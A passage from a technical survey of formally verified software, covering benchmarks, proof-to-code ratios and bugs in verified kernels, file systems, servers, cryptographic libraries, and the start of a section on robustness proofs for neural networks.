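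The researchers sent network packets to a small Arm computer, which had to send each one straight back. On one core, LionsOS handled the full gigabit per second with about a third of the processor's time to spare. Linux ran out of processor time at about half that rate. On an Intel machine with a 10-gigabit connection, LionsOS again handled the full rate on one core, while Linux reached its limit at about 4 gigabits per second. Linux did better when reading more than five files from one folder, because it caches the folder's contents and LionsOS does not.

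LionsOS is fast mainly because it does less than Linux. Its driver for the Arm computer's network hardware has 569 lines of code, compared with 4,775 in Linux. When building a system, its designers fix decisions such as how to share the network, whereas Linux has to suit almost any use.

The researchers also tested how much the speed of seL4's messages mattered. They added a delay of 865 cycles to every kernel call to imitate Fiasco.OC, then 3,585 cycles to imitate Zircon. LionsOS still handled all the traffic on the Intel machine, though only just with the longer delay. Removing the estimated overhead of messages made little difference. This suggests users would hardly notice that the verified seL4 was 21 cycles slower than OKL4.

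Most of LionsOS has no proof yet, and *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* leaves verification for later. The system ran on the newer version of seL4 with limits on processor time, whose correctness proof was unfinished in 2025. Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues used automatic tools to verify the small library through which LionsOS programs use seL4 (*Verifying the seL4 Microkit*, 2024), and other researchers have verified a high-performance network driver. The LionsOS team checked models of the components for deadlocks in the signals between programs, but this does not prove anything about the code.

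The Linux comparison therefore shows that a system designed for verification can be fast, but finishing the proof might still require changes that slow it down. Heiser expects automatic tools to be able to verify most components, since each has fewer than 500 lines of code. LionsOS could apparently slow down somewhat and still use less processor time than Linux, which used more than twice as much for the same traffic on one Arm core.

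## Verified file systems, servers and hypervisors since 2014

The verified version of seL4 uses only one processor core and stores nothing on disk. Most file systems, databases and servers have to handle several tasks at once, survive a power cut during a disk write, or both. The first teams to verify such software kept the proofs manageable by limiting how much the software could do at once, which made it slow. Later teams removed many of these limits.

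### Why concurrency and crashes make proofs harder

A proof about an ordinary program follows one sequence of steps, but if two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) share data, their steps can interleave. Two threads of ten steps each can run in 184,756 orders, and the program has to be correct in all of them. Suppose both threads add 1 to a counter that contains 5. If each reads the 5 before the other has written, both write 6 and one addition is lost. A lock prevents this by making one thread wait until the other has finished. With a single lock for all the data, the proof is almost as simple as for one thread, but the threads spend much of their time waiting.

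Crashes cause a similar problem. Moving a file from one directory to another changes two blocks on the disk, and if the power fails between the two writes, the file may be in neither directory. Disks also reorder writes, so a crash with n writes to different blocks outstanding can leave the disk in any of 2^n states.

File systems usually solve this with a log. The file system first writes both changes to a separate area of the disk, then adds a record that commits them, and only then changes the directories. After a crash, a recovery program repeats the logged changes if it finds the commit record and ignores them otherwise. The file system has to "sync", or wait for the disk to confirm its writes, before it can rely on them. Proofs are simplest if it syncs at the end of every operation, because a crash can then affect only the operation in progress. But a sync can take milliseconds, long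 enough for a processor to execute millions of instructions.

### File storage, from FSCQ to DaisyNFS

FSCQ, which MIT researchers completed in 2015, was the first file system with a machine-checked proof that it recovers correctly from crashes. A procedure's specification ordinarily has a precondition, which must hold before the procedure runs, and a postcondition, which holds afterwards. As *The Design and Implementation of a Verified File System* (2020) explains, FSCQ's specifications add a crash condition, which must hold if the machine stops while the procedure is running. For a procedure that replaces the contents of one block, the crash condition could be that the block holds either the old contents or the new. Most of the file system is built on top of a log, so only the log's proof has to deal with crashes in detail.

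FSCQ ran in one thread and synced after every operation. Its developers compared it with ext4, the standard Linux file system, also set to sync every time. Delivering an email took 64 milliseconds on ext4 and 118 on FSCQ. An unverified file system with a design much like FSCQ's, from the small teaching system xv6, took 103. Most of the gap between FSCQ and ext4 therefore came from the simple design FSCQ shared with xv6, which needed four syncs for each group of changes, while ext4 needed two. Each email involved ten such groups and each sync took about 2.8 milliseconds, so the syncs alone would take about 112 milliseconds with the simple design and 56 with ext4's. The remaining 15 milliseconds came from FSCQ's Haskell code, which used about four times as much processor time as xv6's C.

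By default, ext4 does not sync after every operation and is much faster, so ordinary users would have noticed a bigger slowdown with FSCQ. Several researchers spent about a year and a half on FSCQ. Its code and proofs total about 31,000 lines, compared with 3,000 for the xv6 file system, but they are too intertwined to calculate a proof-to-code ratio.

Two later projects recovered some of the speed. Yggdrasil used a solver for its proofs and was 3 to 150 times faster than FSCQ, though it still ran in one thread and could be up to ten times slower than ext4's default mode. *Storage Systems are Distributed Systems* (Hance, Lattuada and colleagues, 2020) gives Yggdrasil's proof-to-code ratio as 1 to 300. Yggdrasil's method gave up generality, since it requires every operation to have a bounded number of steps, which rules out searching a tree of arbitrary depth.

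DFSCQ, a successor to FSCQ, could keep changes in memory until a program asked for a sync, which required a more complicated specification of what might survive a crash. DFSCQ was about a third as fast as ext4 in two tests. It wrote large files to a solid-state disk at 103 megabytes a second, against 295 for ext4, and created 1,618 small files a second, against 4,977.

These systems could not use several cores at once. Flashix, a verified file system for flash storage, later allowed concurrent access to different files but kept a single lock on the whole directory tree, so operations that create or move files cannot run at the same time.

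*Verifying the DaisyNFS concurrent and crash-safe file system with sequential reasoning* (Chajed, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to use finer locks without considering concurrency in every proof. DaisyNFS is a server for NFS, a protocol that lets computers use files stored on another machine. Each file operation runs as a transaction, a group of reads and writes that appears to happen all at once. The transaction system locks each piece of data the operation touches and holds the locks until the operation ends. A log ensures that after a crash either all of the operation's changes are present or none are.

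The team proved in Rocq that any operations that share data only through this layer's transactions behave as if they had run one at a time, with no crash partway through. They could then verify the rest of the file system with ordinary sequential proofs in Dafny. These proofs needed about two lines per line of code, while the transaction layer, including the log beneath it, needed about 20. The whole system has roughly 46,000 lines of proof for 5,700 lines of code, or 8 to 1. The transaction layer accounts for less than a third of the code and about 85% of the proof.

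DaisyNFS also had to avoid copying data. Dafny's built-in collections never change once created, which makes proofs easy, but they were unacceptably slow after translation into Go, which DaisyNFS runs in. The developers therefore first wrote the directory code and similar parts in a simple, slow style. They then replaced this code with a faster version that edits bytes in place, using the slow version as its specification.

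Chajed and colleagues compared DaisyNFS with Linux's NFS server and ext4, in a mode that gives the same protection against crashes. DaisyNFS had about 60% of the Linux server's throughput when creating and deleting small files, because it made more, and less sequential, disk requests. On large files and a software build, the two were about equally fast. DaisyNFS's throughput rose with more clients, but its peak was still 60% of the Linux server's. Performance has improved since DFSCQ, but by less than these figures suggest, because ext4's default mode is about 60% faster than the strict mode used in this comparison on work that writes a lot of data.

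One developer built and verified the first working version of the file operations in three months, using an existing verified log. Later additions, such as bigger directories, took two to five days each.

DaisyNFS has no symbolic or hard links, and its proof does not rule out deadlock, in which operations wait for each other forever. *Using Dynamically Layered Definite Releases for Verifying the RefFS File System* (2024) proves that another concurrent file system, RefFS, cannot deadlock. RefFS performs better overall than AtomFS, an earlier verified file system without this guarantee, so the stronger proof did not make it slower. According to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), most proofs about file systems assume that the disk behaves correctly and leave out the disk driver and interrupts.

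### Servers and databases, from IronFleet to VeriBetrKV

IronFleet, from Microsoft Research in 2015, consists of two verified distributed systems and the method used to build them. IronRSL keeps copies of a service on several machines so that it survives the failure of some of them. IronKV spreads a table of keys and values across machines. Each machine runs a single thread that repeatedly receives messages, computes and then sends messages. Other machines cannot see the computation until the messages go out, so the proof can treat each round as a single step.

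An unverified Go program that did the same job as IronRSL handled up to 2.4 times as many requests per second. IronKV managed between 25% and 75% of the throughput of Redis, a popular unverified store. The developers attributed part of the gap directly to verification. Data structures that change in place were hard to verify, and every optimisation needed a proof, so they had time for fewer. They compiled the Dafny code to C#, which checks types while the program runs, even though the proof had already shown that these checks would succeed. Handling several requests in one round made IronRSL much faster, but took two to three person-months to add.

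The two systems have 5,114 lines of code and 39,253 lines of proof, or about 7.7 lines of proof per line of code. Developing them and the method took 3.7 person-years. About a quarter of the proof shows that the systems eventually do what clients ask, a guarantee that most storage proofs leave out.

IronKV holds its data in memory and loses it in a crash. Hance and colleagues extended the method to VeriBetrKV, a key-value store that keeps its data on disk. They observed that a disk is much like another machine on a network, because replies to a program's requests arrive later and possibly out of order. In their model, a crash restarts the program, and any unconfirmed write may have left old, new or corrupt data on the disk. The proof guarantees that after a crash the store returns to a consistent earlier state, no older than the last sync the user requested. VeriBetrKV can therefore delay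 most of its disk writes, which FSCQ could not do.

VeriBetrKV also uses a better data structure, the Bε-tree, in which new entries collect in the upper levels and move down in batches, so one disk write can carry many insertions. With a hard disk, it made about 5,600 insertions a second. That was 24 times as many as BerkeleyDB, an older unverified database (233), but an eighth as many as RocksDB, a highly tuned modern one (44,670). Hance and colleagues describe its query performance in their summary as similar to that of unverified databases, but in their hard-disk tests its queries were about four times slower than on either.

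VeriBetrKV is slower than RocksDB for reasons that have little to do with the proof. To answer a query, it reads a whole tree node of 1.5 megabytes, while RocksDB usually reads 4 to 8 kilobytes. It also wastes some of its memory, which makes queries roughly twice as slow. During insertions, it stops computing while it waits for the disk. Its developers thought they could fix the reading problem by changing how they store nodes. VeriBetrKV uses only one thread, and the tests limited every database to one core, so RocksDB's advantage would probably be larger on a machine with many cores.

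VeriBetrKV has seven lines of proof for each line of code. That ratio is no higher than IronKV's, although VeriBetrKV has more than three times as much code. For comparison, RocksDB has about one line of tests per line of code.

### Ownership rules and Verus

Much of the proof in systems like IronFleet deals with memory. If two names refer to the same list, a change made through one also affects the other, so after every change the verifier must work out which facts about other data still hold. Li, Lattuada and colleagues (2022) explain that solver-based verifiers such as Dafny handle this poorly in large systems.

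Ownership rules avoid the problem by allowing each piece of data only one owner. In this simplified example, the list passes from a to b:

```
b = a            b now owns the list
insert(b, 7)
print(a)         rejected: a no longer owns it
```

The compiler rejects the last line with an ordinary type check. Since nothing else can refer to b's list, the verifier can assume without a proof that inserting 7 leaves all other data unchanged.

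Hance and colleagues added rules of this kind to Dafny and measured their effect by writing two parts of VeriBetrKV with and without them. The proof for a hash table shrank by 37%, from 1,678 lines to 1,063, and the proof for a search tree by 31%, from 2,220 lines to 1,531. Speed changed little. The comparison is unusually clean because the same team wrote both versions to do the same job.

Verus is an automatic verifier for Rust, a programming language that applies ownership rules to all ordinary programs. *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (2024) notes that simple functions may need only a specification, but code with loops or collections often also needs hints such as loop invariants.

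Verified Rust can run about as fast as C because Rust, unlike the C# used in IronFleet, has no garbage collector searching for unused memory while the program runs.

Verus makes checking fast by giving the solver as few facts as possible. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Proof Synthesis in Rust* (2023) notes that this requires programmers to write more annotations than in Dafny, such as restating the facts they need inside each loop. Use of Verus is still limited. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a collection of nearly all the open-source systems verified with it, which contains eight systems and fewer than 200,000 lines.

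### Kernels and hypervisors on several cores

In 2016 researchers at Yale University verified CertiKOS, a kernel of about 6,500 lines that runs on several cores and has separate locks for different data. Hance and colleagues describe its proof as a series of layers, each of which refines the one above. A low layer might contain a queue with its lock and the steps for adding an item. The next layer up treats "add an item" as a single action, so proofs there need not mention the lock. A proof about one core assumes only that the other cores follow the same locking rules. The proof was long, at roughly 15 lines per line of code. Ten years later, seL4 still lacked a proof for multicore use.

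SeKVM, from Columbia University in 2021, adds verification to KVM, Linux's existing hypervisor, which runs several virtual machines on one computer. The Columbia team moved the code that controls access to the virtual machines' memory into a core of about 3,800 lines and verified it, with about seven lines of proof per line of code. The team proved that the rest of Linux, even if an attacker has taken it over, cannot read or change the virtual machines' private data. Most applications ran less than 10% slower than on ordinary KVM.

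KVM/370, a similar design from the 1970s, ran at about half the speed of the ordinary IBM system. SeKVM's slowdown is under 10%, and SeKVM also has a proof of its core's code. Part of the improvement is due to modern processors, which have built-in support for virtual machines.

Atmosphere, a microkernel that researchers at the University of Utah described in 2025, is written in Rust and verified with Verus. It needed about three lines of proof per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4 in 2009, and passes messages at about the same speed as seL4. The ratio is lower partly because of Rust's ownership rules and the solver, but also because the Utah team designed the kernel for its verifier from the start and used a single lock for the entire kernel, as some of the early file systems did. A single lock slows a microkernel less than it would slow Linux, because programs spend less of their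 time inside a microkernel.

### When a proof makes faster code possible

Every request to Amazon's cloud services goes through an authorization engine, which decides whether the customer's rules allow it. The engine handles about a billion requests a second. A small mistake could expose private data or lock customers out, so changing the engine to make it faster was risky. Over four years, Amazon's engineers wrote a replacement in Dafny, proved that it followed a specification of the rules, and compared its decisions with the old engine's on real requests. Amazon put the new engine into service in 2024 and reported that it was three times as fast as the old one.

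For example, suppose a rule denying access overrides any rule that grants it. A simple program checks every rule, while a faster one stops at the first matching denial. The shortcut is safe only if no later rule could change the answer. Tests can try only some of the possible sets of rules, but a proof that the two programs always agree covers them all, so engineers can use the faster one with much less risk. Amazon's result does not show that verified code is inherently faster, since an unverified rewrite might have brought the same gain, though the company might not have been willing to deploy it.

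Keel, a small checker that runs inside the Linux kernel, allows a closer comparison. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel to process network traffic or monitor the system. Before running one, the kernel checks that it is safe, but this check is crude and rejects some safe programs. For example, a program might write a record of u bytes into an 800-byte buffer, then a second record of at most 800 − u bytes after it. The second record always fits, but the kernel tracks its starting point and length separately, each as a range from 0 to 800. It therefore calculates that the record could end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

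The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), a research extension to Linux, solves this by letting a solver outside the kernel prove that such a program is safe, and a checker inside the kernel then checks the proof. *Keel* (2026) reports 13 bugs that Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte found while formalising BCF's checker. One rule did not account for machine numbers wrapping round. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 gives −128, so the rule could "prove" a false statement, from which anything follows. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte used this rule to build a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for any safety condition. An attacker could have used such a proof to load an unsafe program into the kernel.

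Keel is a verified replacement for this checker. It was written and proved in Lean, then printed as C, because the kernel cannot run Lean programs. About 98.6% of the proofs that the kernel receives are small and take either checker 12 to 13 microseconds. For the remaining 1.4%, the median time falls from 110 microseconds to 55, which makes Keel 1.3 times faster overall. Users would not notice the speedup, because checking proofs takes at most 1.2% of the time needed to load a program.

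Keel is faster because of how it stores formulas. BCF's checker may store the same formula several times, so it has to compare formulas piece by piece to test whether they are equal. Keel stores each formula once, so it only has to compare their positions. It keeps all formulas in one array, and when the array grows too large, Keel discards those it no longer needs and moves the rest together. If the code failed to update a reference after such a move, a later step could use the wrong formula. The proof rules this out for every input, so the developers could use the technique in a part of the kernel where a mistake would be dangerous.

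Besides being faster, Keel rejects the forged proofs that BCF's checker accepted, and in tests outside the kernel it accepted 16 valid proofs that BCF's checker had rejected. A further proof about Keel itself shows that its running time and memory use grow at most linearly with input size, so an attacker cannot stall the kernel with a small file designed to be slow to check. Keel enforces these limits with two counters, which add about 2% to the checking time on the largest proofs. It typically uses 13 kilobytes of memory, compared with 10 for BCF's checker.

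The proof that the C code matches the Lean checker and the proof of the time and memory limits total about 65,000 lines. That is 14 times the size of the Lean source from which the C is printed, and 10 times the size of the C itself. About 16,000 more lines prove that the checker's logic is sound. AI tools developed the proofs under the researchers' direction, so these line counts are a poor guide to human labour. Maintenance seems to take less work than the ratios suggest, at least for the most likely kind of change. Adding 13 new rules took 633 lines of Lean and did not change any of the C functions.

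Cai and colleagues tested Keel in a version of Linux 6.19 with BCF's additions, but Keel is not part of standard Linux. Its guarantee still depends on the kernel's own code producing the right safety condition.

### Where the remaining bugs were

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, including IronFleet, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified parts to the network and disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols, whereas earlier studies had found serious protocol bugs in unverified distributed systems.

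DaisyNFS shows the same pattern. A colleague of its developers tested it with an NFS testing tool that sends a wider range of requests than ordinary Linux clients do, and found 11 bugs. Six were in about 1,100 lines of unverified code, mostly where the server decodes requests, and three were in the specification. The other two came from gaps in the official NFS standard, which does not prohibit placing a directory inside itself.

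Teams therefore still have to test verified software, although they can concentrate the tests on the boundary and the specification. Cai and colleagues gave Keel and BCF's checker 64 million deliberately altered proofs to see whether the printed C behaved as their model of C predicted. Keel never crashed or leaked memory, but the tests exposed several of the bugs in BCF's checker, including two that every other method had missed.

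## Verified cryptography since 2016

Cryptographic libraries encrypt data, check signatures and let two computers agree on a secret key. Verified cryptographic code has replaced unverified code in products with billions of users, and it is often faster.

### Why cryptography suits proof

Cryptographic functions are short. TweetNaCl, a small but complete library, has 700 lines of C. The functions also usually run in one thread and store nothing on disk, so they avoid most of what made file systems and kernels hard to verify.

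Their specifications are short too. *HACL∗* (Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) specifies the arithmetic behind Poly1305, a method for detecting altered messages, in six lines. The longest line only defines multiplying a by b as taking the remainder when a × b is divided by 2^130 − 5.

Cryptographic programmers also follow a rule called constant-time coding. Secret data must not affect which instructions run or which memory addresses the program reads, because an attacker could detect the difference by timing the program. The rule makes proofs easier too, because one symbolic simulation can cover every input of a given length if the function runs the same instructions whatever the data.

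Programmers have a strong motive to verify this code because they tune it heavily and a rare arithmetic error can let an attacker work out a private key. Zinzindohoué and colleagues counted 11 published vulnerabilities in OpenSSL's core cryptographic functions since 2016: six memory errors, three timing leaks and two arithmetic errors. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2019) quotes messages about an overflow in OpenSSL's multiplication for one elliptic curve. At least one attempted fix was still wrong, and a later one made the code slightly slower on some processors.

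### One multiplication, proved in three ways

Curve25519 is an elliptic curve that two computers can use to agree on a secret key. Most of the work is multiplying 255-bit numbers modulo the prime 2^255 − 19. Ordinary registers hold only 64 bits, so programs split each number into pieces called limbs.

The method is easier to follow with a smaller prime, 2^10 − 3 = 1021, and two limbs of five bits each. Write a = a0 + 32·a1 and b = b0 + 32·b1. Then

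a × b = a0·b0 + 32·(a0·b1 + a1·b0) + 1024·a1·b1.

Since 1024 is 3 more than 1021, the program can replace 1024 with 3 without changing the remainder. The two limbs of the result are therefore

```
r0 = a0*b0 + 3*a1*b1
r1 = a0*b1 + a1*b0
```

For a = 100 and b = 200, the limbs of a are 4 and 3, and the limbs of b are 8 and 6. This gives r0 = 86 and r1 = 48, which represent 86 + 32 × 48 = 1622. Both 1622 and the full product, 20,000, leave a remainder of 601 when divided by 1021.

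The 86 no longer fits into five bits, so the program eventually has to carry the excess into r1. Carrying takes time, so fast programs delay it. With 16-bit registers, r0 cannot overflow as long as no input limb exceeds 127. A programmer can therefore multiply two sums of four numbers each without carrying first, because no limb of either sum exceeds 4 × 31 = 124. With five numbers in each sum, a limb can reach 155 and r0 can overflow. This happens only when several limbs are large, so tests could easily miss it.

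Fiat Cryptography, from MIT, generates such code from a template that its developers proved correct in Rocq for a family of primes and any number of limbs. If a user supplies the prime 1021 and asks for two limbs, the tool does all the calculations that depend only on these choices, which leaves the two lines above and the carries. It also works out the largest value each variable can take, to ensure that nothing overflows. Programmers used to write this code by hand for each prime and each register size. Erbsen and colleagues generated it for 80 primes, and its speed matched that of the fastest known C code.

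HACL* is a library from the French institute INRIA, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University. Its programmers write the two lines themselves in F*, a language built for verification, and state that no input limb exceeds 127. F* uses a solver to check that the result equals (a × b) mod 1021, and another tool translates the program into C. Much of the proof about limbs does not depend on the prime, so the team could reuse it for several algorithms. Users still have to trust the solver, the translator and the C compiler.

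Other projects verify assembly code, where programmers choose each instruction. In Vale, the programmer writes assembly with annotations for an automatic verifier. EverCrypt combines code from Vale and HACL* and picks the fastest version that the user's processor supports. Jasmin gives programmers nearly as much control as assembly but adds features such as loops and functions, and it has a verified compiler. Proofs about Jasmin programs are usually written in a separate tool, EasyCrypt, which scales poorly to the lowest-level routines. *Jazzline* (Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, 2026) connects Jasmin to CryptoLine, a more automatic tool for verifying the arithmetic in those routines.

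Engineers on Amazon's s2n-bignum library write and tune the machine code, then prove it correct. *The s2n-bignum library of formally verified ECC software* (Harrison, 2024) shows the theorem for a routine that multiplies two 384-bit numbers. If the input areas of memory contain a and b, and the output area does not overlap the program or the inputs in a harmful way, then the output area will contain a × b when the routine finishes. The theorem also lists everything else that the routine may change. The proof covers the actual bytes of the compiled file. However, writing machine code takes much more work than writing C.

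### Curve25519 from 2017 to 2026

Zinzindohoué and colleagues timed HACL* on an Intel Broadwell processor and on a Raspberry Pi 3, which has an Arm Cortex-A53. lib25519 (2026) reports measurements on the same two processor designs for lib25519, a library written for speed, and two competitors. The table gives the cycles needed to calculate one shared secret.

| Year | Code | Machine-checked proof | Broadwell | Cortex-A53 |
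|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | OpenSSL, C version | no | 358,764 | 890,283 |
| 2017 | Libsodium, C version | no | 162,184 | 810,893 |
| 2017 | HACL* | yes | 154,580 | 833,177 |
| 2026 | OpenSSL 4.0.1 | no | 121,170 | 508,113 |
| 2026 | lib25519 | not stated | 93,464 | 141,986 |
| 2026 | s2n-bignum | yes | 87,489 | 162,789 |

Verified code caught up with unverified C on 64-bit Intel processors in 2017. HACL* was about 2% faster than the program it was based on, which was the best C version at the time. Part of the gain came from verifying the multiplication, when the team noticed that the original program carried more often than necessary. Removing the extra carries saved about 3,400 cycles.

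Hand-written assembly was still faster. In a separate test on the same Intel machine, the fastest assembly version needed 8% fewer cycles than HACL*, and the gaps were larger for other algorithms. HACL* took 2.3 times as many cycles per byte as OpenSSL's assembly for the ChaCha20 cipher and 3.3 times as many for Poly1305, because the assembly used wider vector instructions. Its Ed25519 signatures were almost six times slower than the fastest assembly. Faster programs look up precomputed points in a table, and the team had not yet found time to verify a lookup that leaks nothing through timing.

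Performance was also poor where the hardware or compiler could not multiply 64-bit numbers into a 128-bit result. On a 32-bit Arm system, HACL* took about three times as long as Libsodium for Curve25519. Compiling with CompCert, which avoids trusting an unverified compiler, raised the Curve25519 time on Intel from 154,580 to 980,692 cycles.

*Verified cryptographic code for everybody* (2021) reports that EverCrypt could match OpenSSL's hand-tuned code. In lib25519's June 2026 tests, s2n-bignum used 3% to 72% fewer cycles than OpenSSL on all 16 processor designs, with the biggest differences on Arm. This is unusually good evidence because a competing project ran the tests and left out some of OpenSSL's overheads, which favours OpenSSL.

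The comparison with lib25519 itself is closer. s2n-bignum is faster on 11 of the 16 processor designs and between 5% and 31% slower on the other five, which include AMD's Zen 3 and Zen 4. With an experimental setting that uses newer instructions, lib25519 needs 53,572 cycles on Zen 4, compared with 87,905 for s2n-bignum. Some of lib25519's code may also have been verified, so the results don't cleanly compare verified with unverified code. But they suggest that verified code can fall behind again whenever processors gain new instructions, until someone writes and verifies code that uses them.

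### Using proofs to make code faster

Harrison and colleagues made RSA, an older method of encryption and signing, up to 94% faster than their earlier code on Amazon's Graviton2 processor. They used a method that needs fewer multiplications and moved part of the work to the processor's vector unit. A program tried many ways of making these changes and kept the fastest. The team then used symbolic simulation to prove that the new code gives the same results as the old code, which already had a proof of correctness.

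For Curve25519 on Arm, s2n-bignum's developers started from very fast assembly that Emil Lenngren had published in 2019 without a proof. They rewrote it in a more orderly form, annotated it for the proof, and used a tool called SLOTHY to find a faster instruction order. These changes and a better method for the final division made the verified version 12% faster than Lenngren's, but much of its speed came from his unverified program. Other libraries can also use the verified code's improvements, and lib25519 already lets users build it with s2n-bignum's code. A verified library that publishes its code is unlikely to remain the fastest for long, because others can copy it.

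CryptOpt, presented in 2023, automates the whole search. It takes a multiplication from Fiat Cryptography, randomly changes the instruction order and register use, times each version on the target processor, and keeps the faster ones. A verified checker then compares the final assembly with the original, another use of translation validation. CryptOpt's developers reported the fastest known arithmetic for Curve25519 on Intel's 12th- and 13th-generation processors. *Formalization of security* (2026), a survey, also reports gains for P-256, another widely used curve.

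The proofs make it much less risky to ship assembly that a random search has rearranged, although, as with Amazon's authorization engine, they did not directly speed up the code.

### Adoption and cost

Firefox was probably the first major browser to use verified cryptographic functions. When Mozilla replaced its Curve25519 code with the HACL* version, throughput rose from 15,100 to 19,500 operations per second (Mozilla, 2017). Mozilla described this as almost 20% faster, but the increase in throughput is 29%. ChaCha20 and Poly1305 followed in later releases (MozillaWiki, *Security/CryptoEngineering/HACL**).

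Chrome uses Google's BoringSSL library, which includes arithmetic generated by Fiat Cryptography for several elliptic curves. Linux has adopted code from HACL* and EverCrypt. Since version 3.12, released in 2023, Python has used HACL* for many of its built-in hash functions, though it normally uses OpenSSL's versions where available.

Amazon's library AWS-LC used verified code from Fiat Cryptography for Curve25519 until Amazon replaced it with verified assembly tuned for particular processors (AWS, 2024). Such tuning matters because, according to Harrison, one multiplication routine can be almost twice as fast as a second on one Arm processor but slower than it on another.

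These projects replaced one function at a time instead of verifying an entire browser or operating system. They could do this because each new function took the same inputs and gave the same outputs as the old one. Replacing a function is much easier than asking users to move to a new kernel or compiler, which helps explain why verified cryptography spread faster than seL4 or CompCert.

The proofs also took fairly little labour. Zinzindohoué and colleagues needed about a person-week for each of the simpler algorithms, such as ChaCha20, and several person-months for those that compute with large numbers. The 2017 library had about 23,000 lines of code and proof, from which the tools generated 7,200 lines of C, a ratio of 3.2 to 1. By 2026, according to Bhargavan's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), 245,000 lines produced 135,000 lines of C and assembly, a ratio of 1.8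 to 1. The ratio probably fell partly because the developers learned to generate several versions of an algorithm, for different processors, from one verified source, so its fall exaggerates the reduction in labour per algorithm.

### Post-quantum code and its flaws

Large quantum computers could break RSA and Curve25519. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published two replacements, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Companies had to write new code for both, so they could plan for verification from the start.

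Amazon's verified version of ML-KEM runs 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as previous implementations on Graviton processors, and 1.5 to 2 times as fast on x86, according to *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*. As with Curve25519, SLOTHY rearranged the Arm assembly, and the team then proved the result correct.

In May 2026 Apple published proofs for the ML-KEM and ML-DSA code in corecrypto, a library on more than 2.5 billion active devices. Apple first proved that its C code matches NIST's standards, which took more than 50,000 proof steps in Isabelle. It then proved that each hand-tuned assembly routine does the same as the C routine it replaces, which was much easier than comparing assembly with the standard directly. The work exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could have produced wrong results in rare cases without failing any existing test. Apple still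 assumes its C compiler is correct, and the ML-DSA proof does not cover every length of message.

A dispute about another library, libcrux, shows that partly verified software can still contain many bugs. Cryspen, which makes libcrux, has verified many core parts of the library's ML-KEM and ML-DSA code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code. One of these, a byte-order mistake, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

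The other four errors were in the specifications and proofs. The ML-KEM specification contained a wrong constant and left out a step of the calculation, and one proof about converting data to bytes was false. The ML-DSA specification of multiplication was wrong, and proofs about the vectorised code assumed it as an axiom, so those proofs did not show that the code was correct.

Bhargavan, of Cryspen, wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, disagreed in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). *The Verification Facade* (2026) reports that the company had counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects by April. The disagreement depends partly on whether "verified code" includes specifications and proofs. Kobeissi's objection matters even if all of the verified code turns out to work, because users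 who rely on a proof lose its guarantee when the specification is wrong.

HACL* has a better record over a longer period. Bhargavan reports that in nine years its developers twice found errors in specifications and had to correct both code and proofs. Bugs appeared more often in the about 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to different platforms. Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in distributed systems.

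### Longer and vaguer specifications

Arithmetic specifications are easy to check because mathematics provides independent tests. The s2n-bignum developers note that a wrong constant for an elliptic curve would almost certainly give the wrong number of points on the curve. They have less confidence in their specification of SHA-3, a hash function, because it reads more like a program. The specifications of ML-KEM and ML-DSA are longer still, and Kobeissi found the four errors in specifications and proofs for these two algorithms.

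Long inputs alone need not prevent verification. Amazon's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes a proof for disk encryption that handles inputs from 16 bytes to 16 megabytes, with special rules for incomplete blocks. AES-XTS has a public standard and changes little, so people can review the specification once and use it for years. The same is true of compression formats, network protocols and many file formats.

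AI wrote the assembly code, specifications and proofs for Verified Garbage, an experimental library announced in November 2026 that supports six families of processors. The developers' main task was review, and they checked the specifications by hand. Verified Garbage (2026) covers every algorithm in Python's widely used "cryptography" package. The approach depends on people being able to recognise a correct specification, which is realistic for a published encryption standard. It would be much harder for a web browser or a spreadsheet, where many requirements exist only as users' expectations and change with each release.

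Proofs can still help speed up such software, because developers can use the existing program as the specification for a faster version. Amazon did this with RSA and Apple with its assembly routines. This method works even if nobody can say exactly what the program should do, but the new version will keep any mistakes in the old one.

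## Proofs about neural networks since 2017 and their price in accuracy

A proof of an encryption routine shows that the code matches a public standard. Nobody can write such a standard for a neural network that recognises cats, because a picture of a cat has no mathematical definition. The network also has no design to reason about. In binary search, the meaning of the variables lo and hi suggests the loop invariant, but training produces thousands or billions of numbers with no stated meaning. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties, most often local robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged.

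### What a robustness proof covers

A classifier f gives every possible label a score and answers with the label that scores highest. Suppose an image x has the correct label y, and each colour value in it is a number from 0 to 1. The network is locally robust at x for a perturbation size ε if

f_y(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other label j and every image x′ with |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for all i.

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. At ε = 2/255, each value may move up or down by up to two steps of brightness. Even with only whole steps, this allows up to 5^3072 versions of each photograph, far too many to test.

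Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved the answer stable. The proof does not cover rotated or blurred versions of the image. Someone would have to run the verifier again for a new photograph, and a successful proof would show only that the answer is stable, because nobody would have checked whether it is correct.

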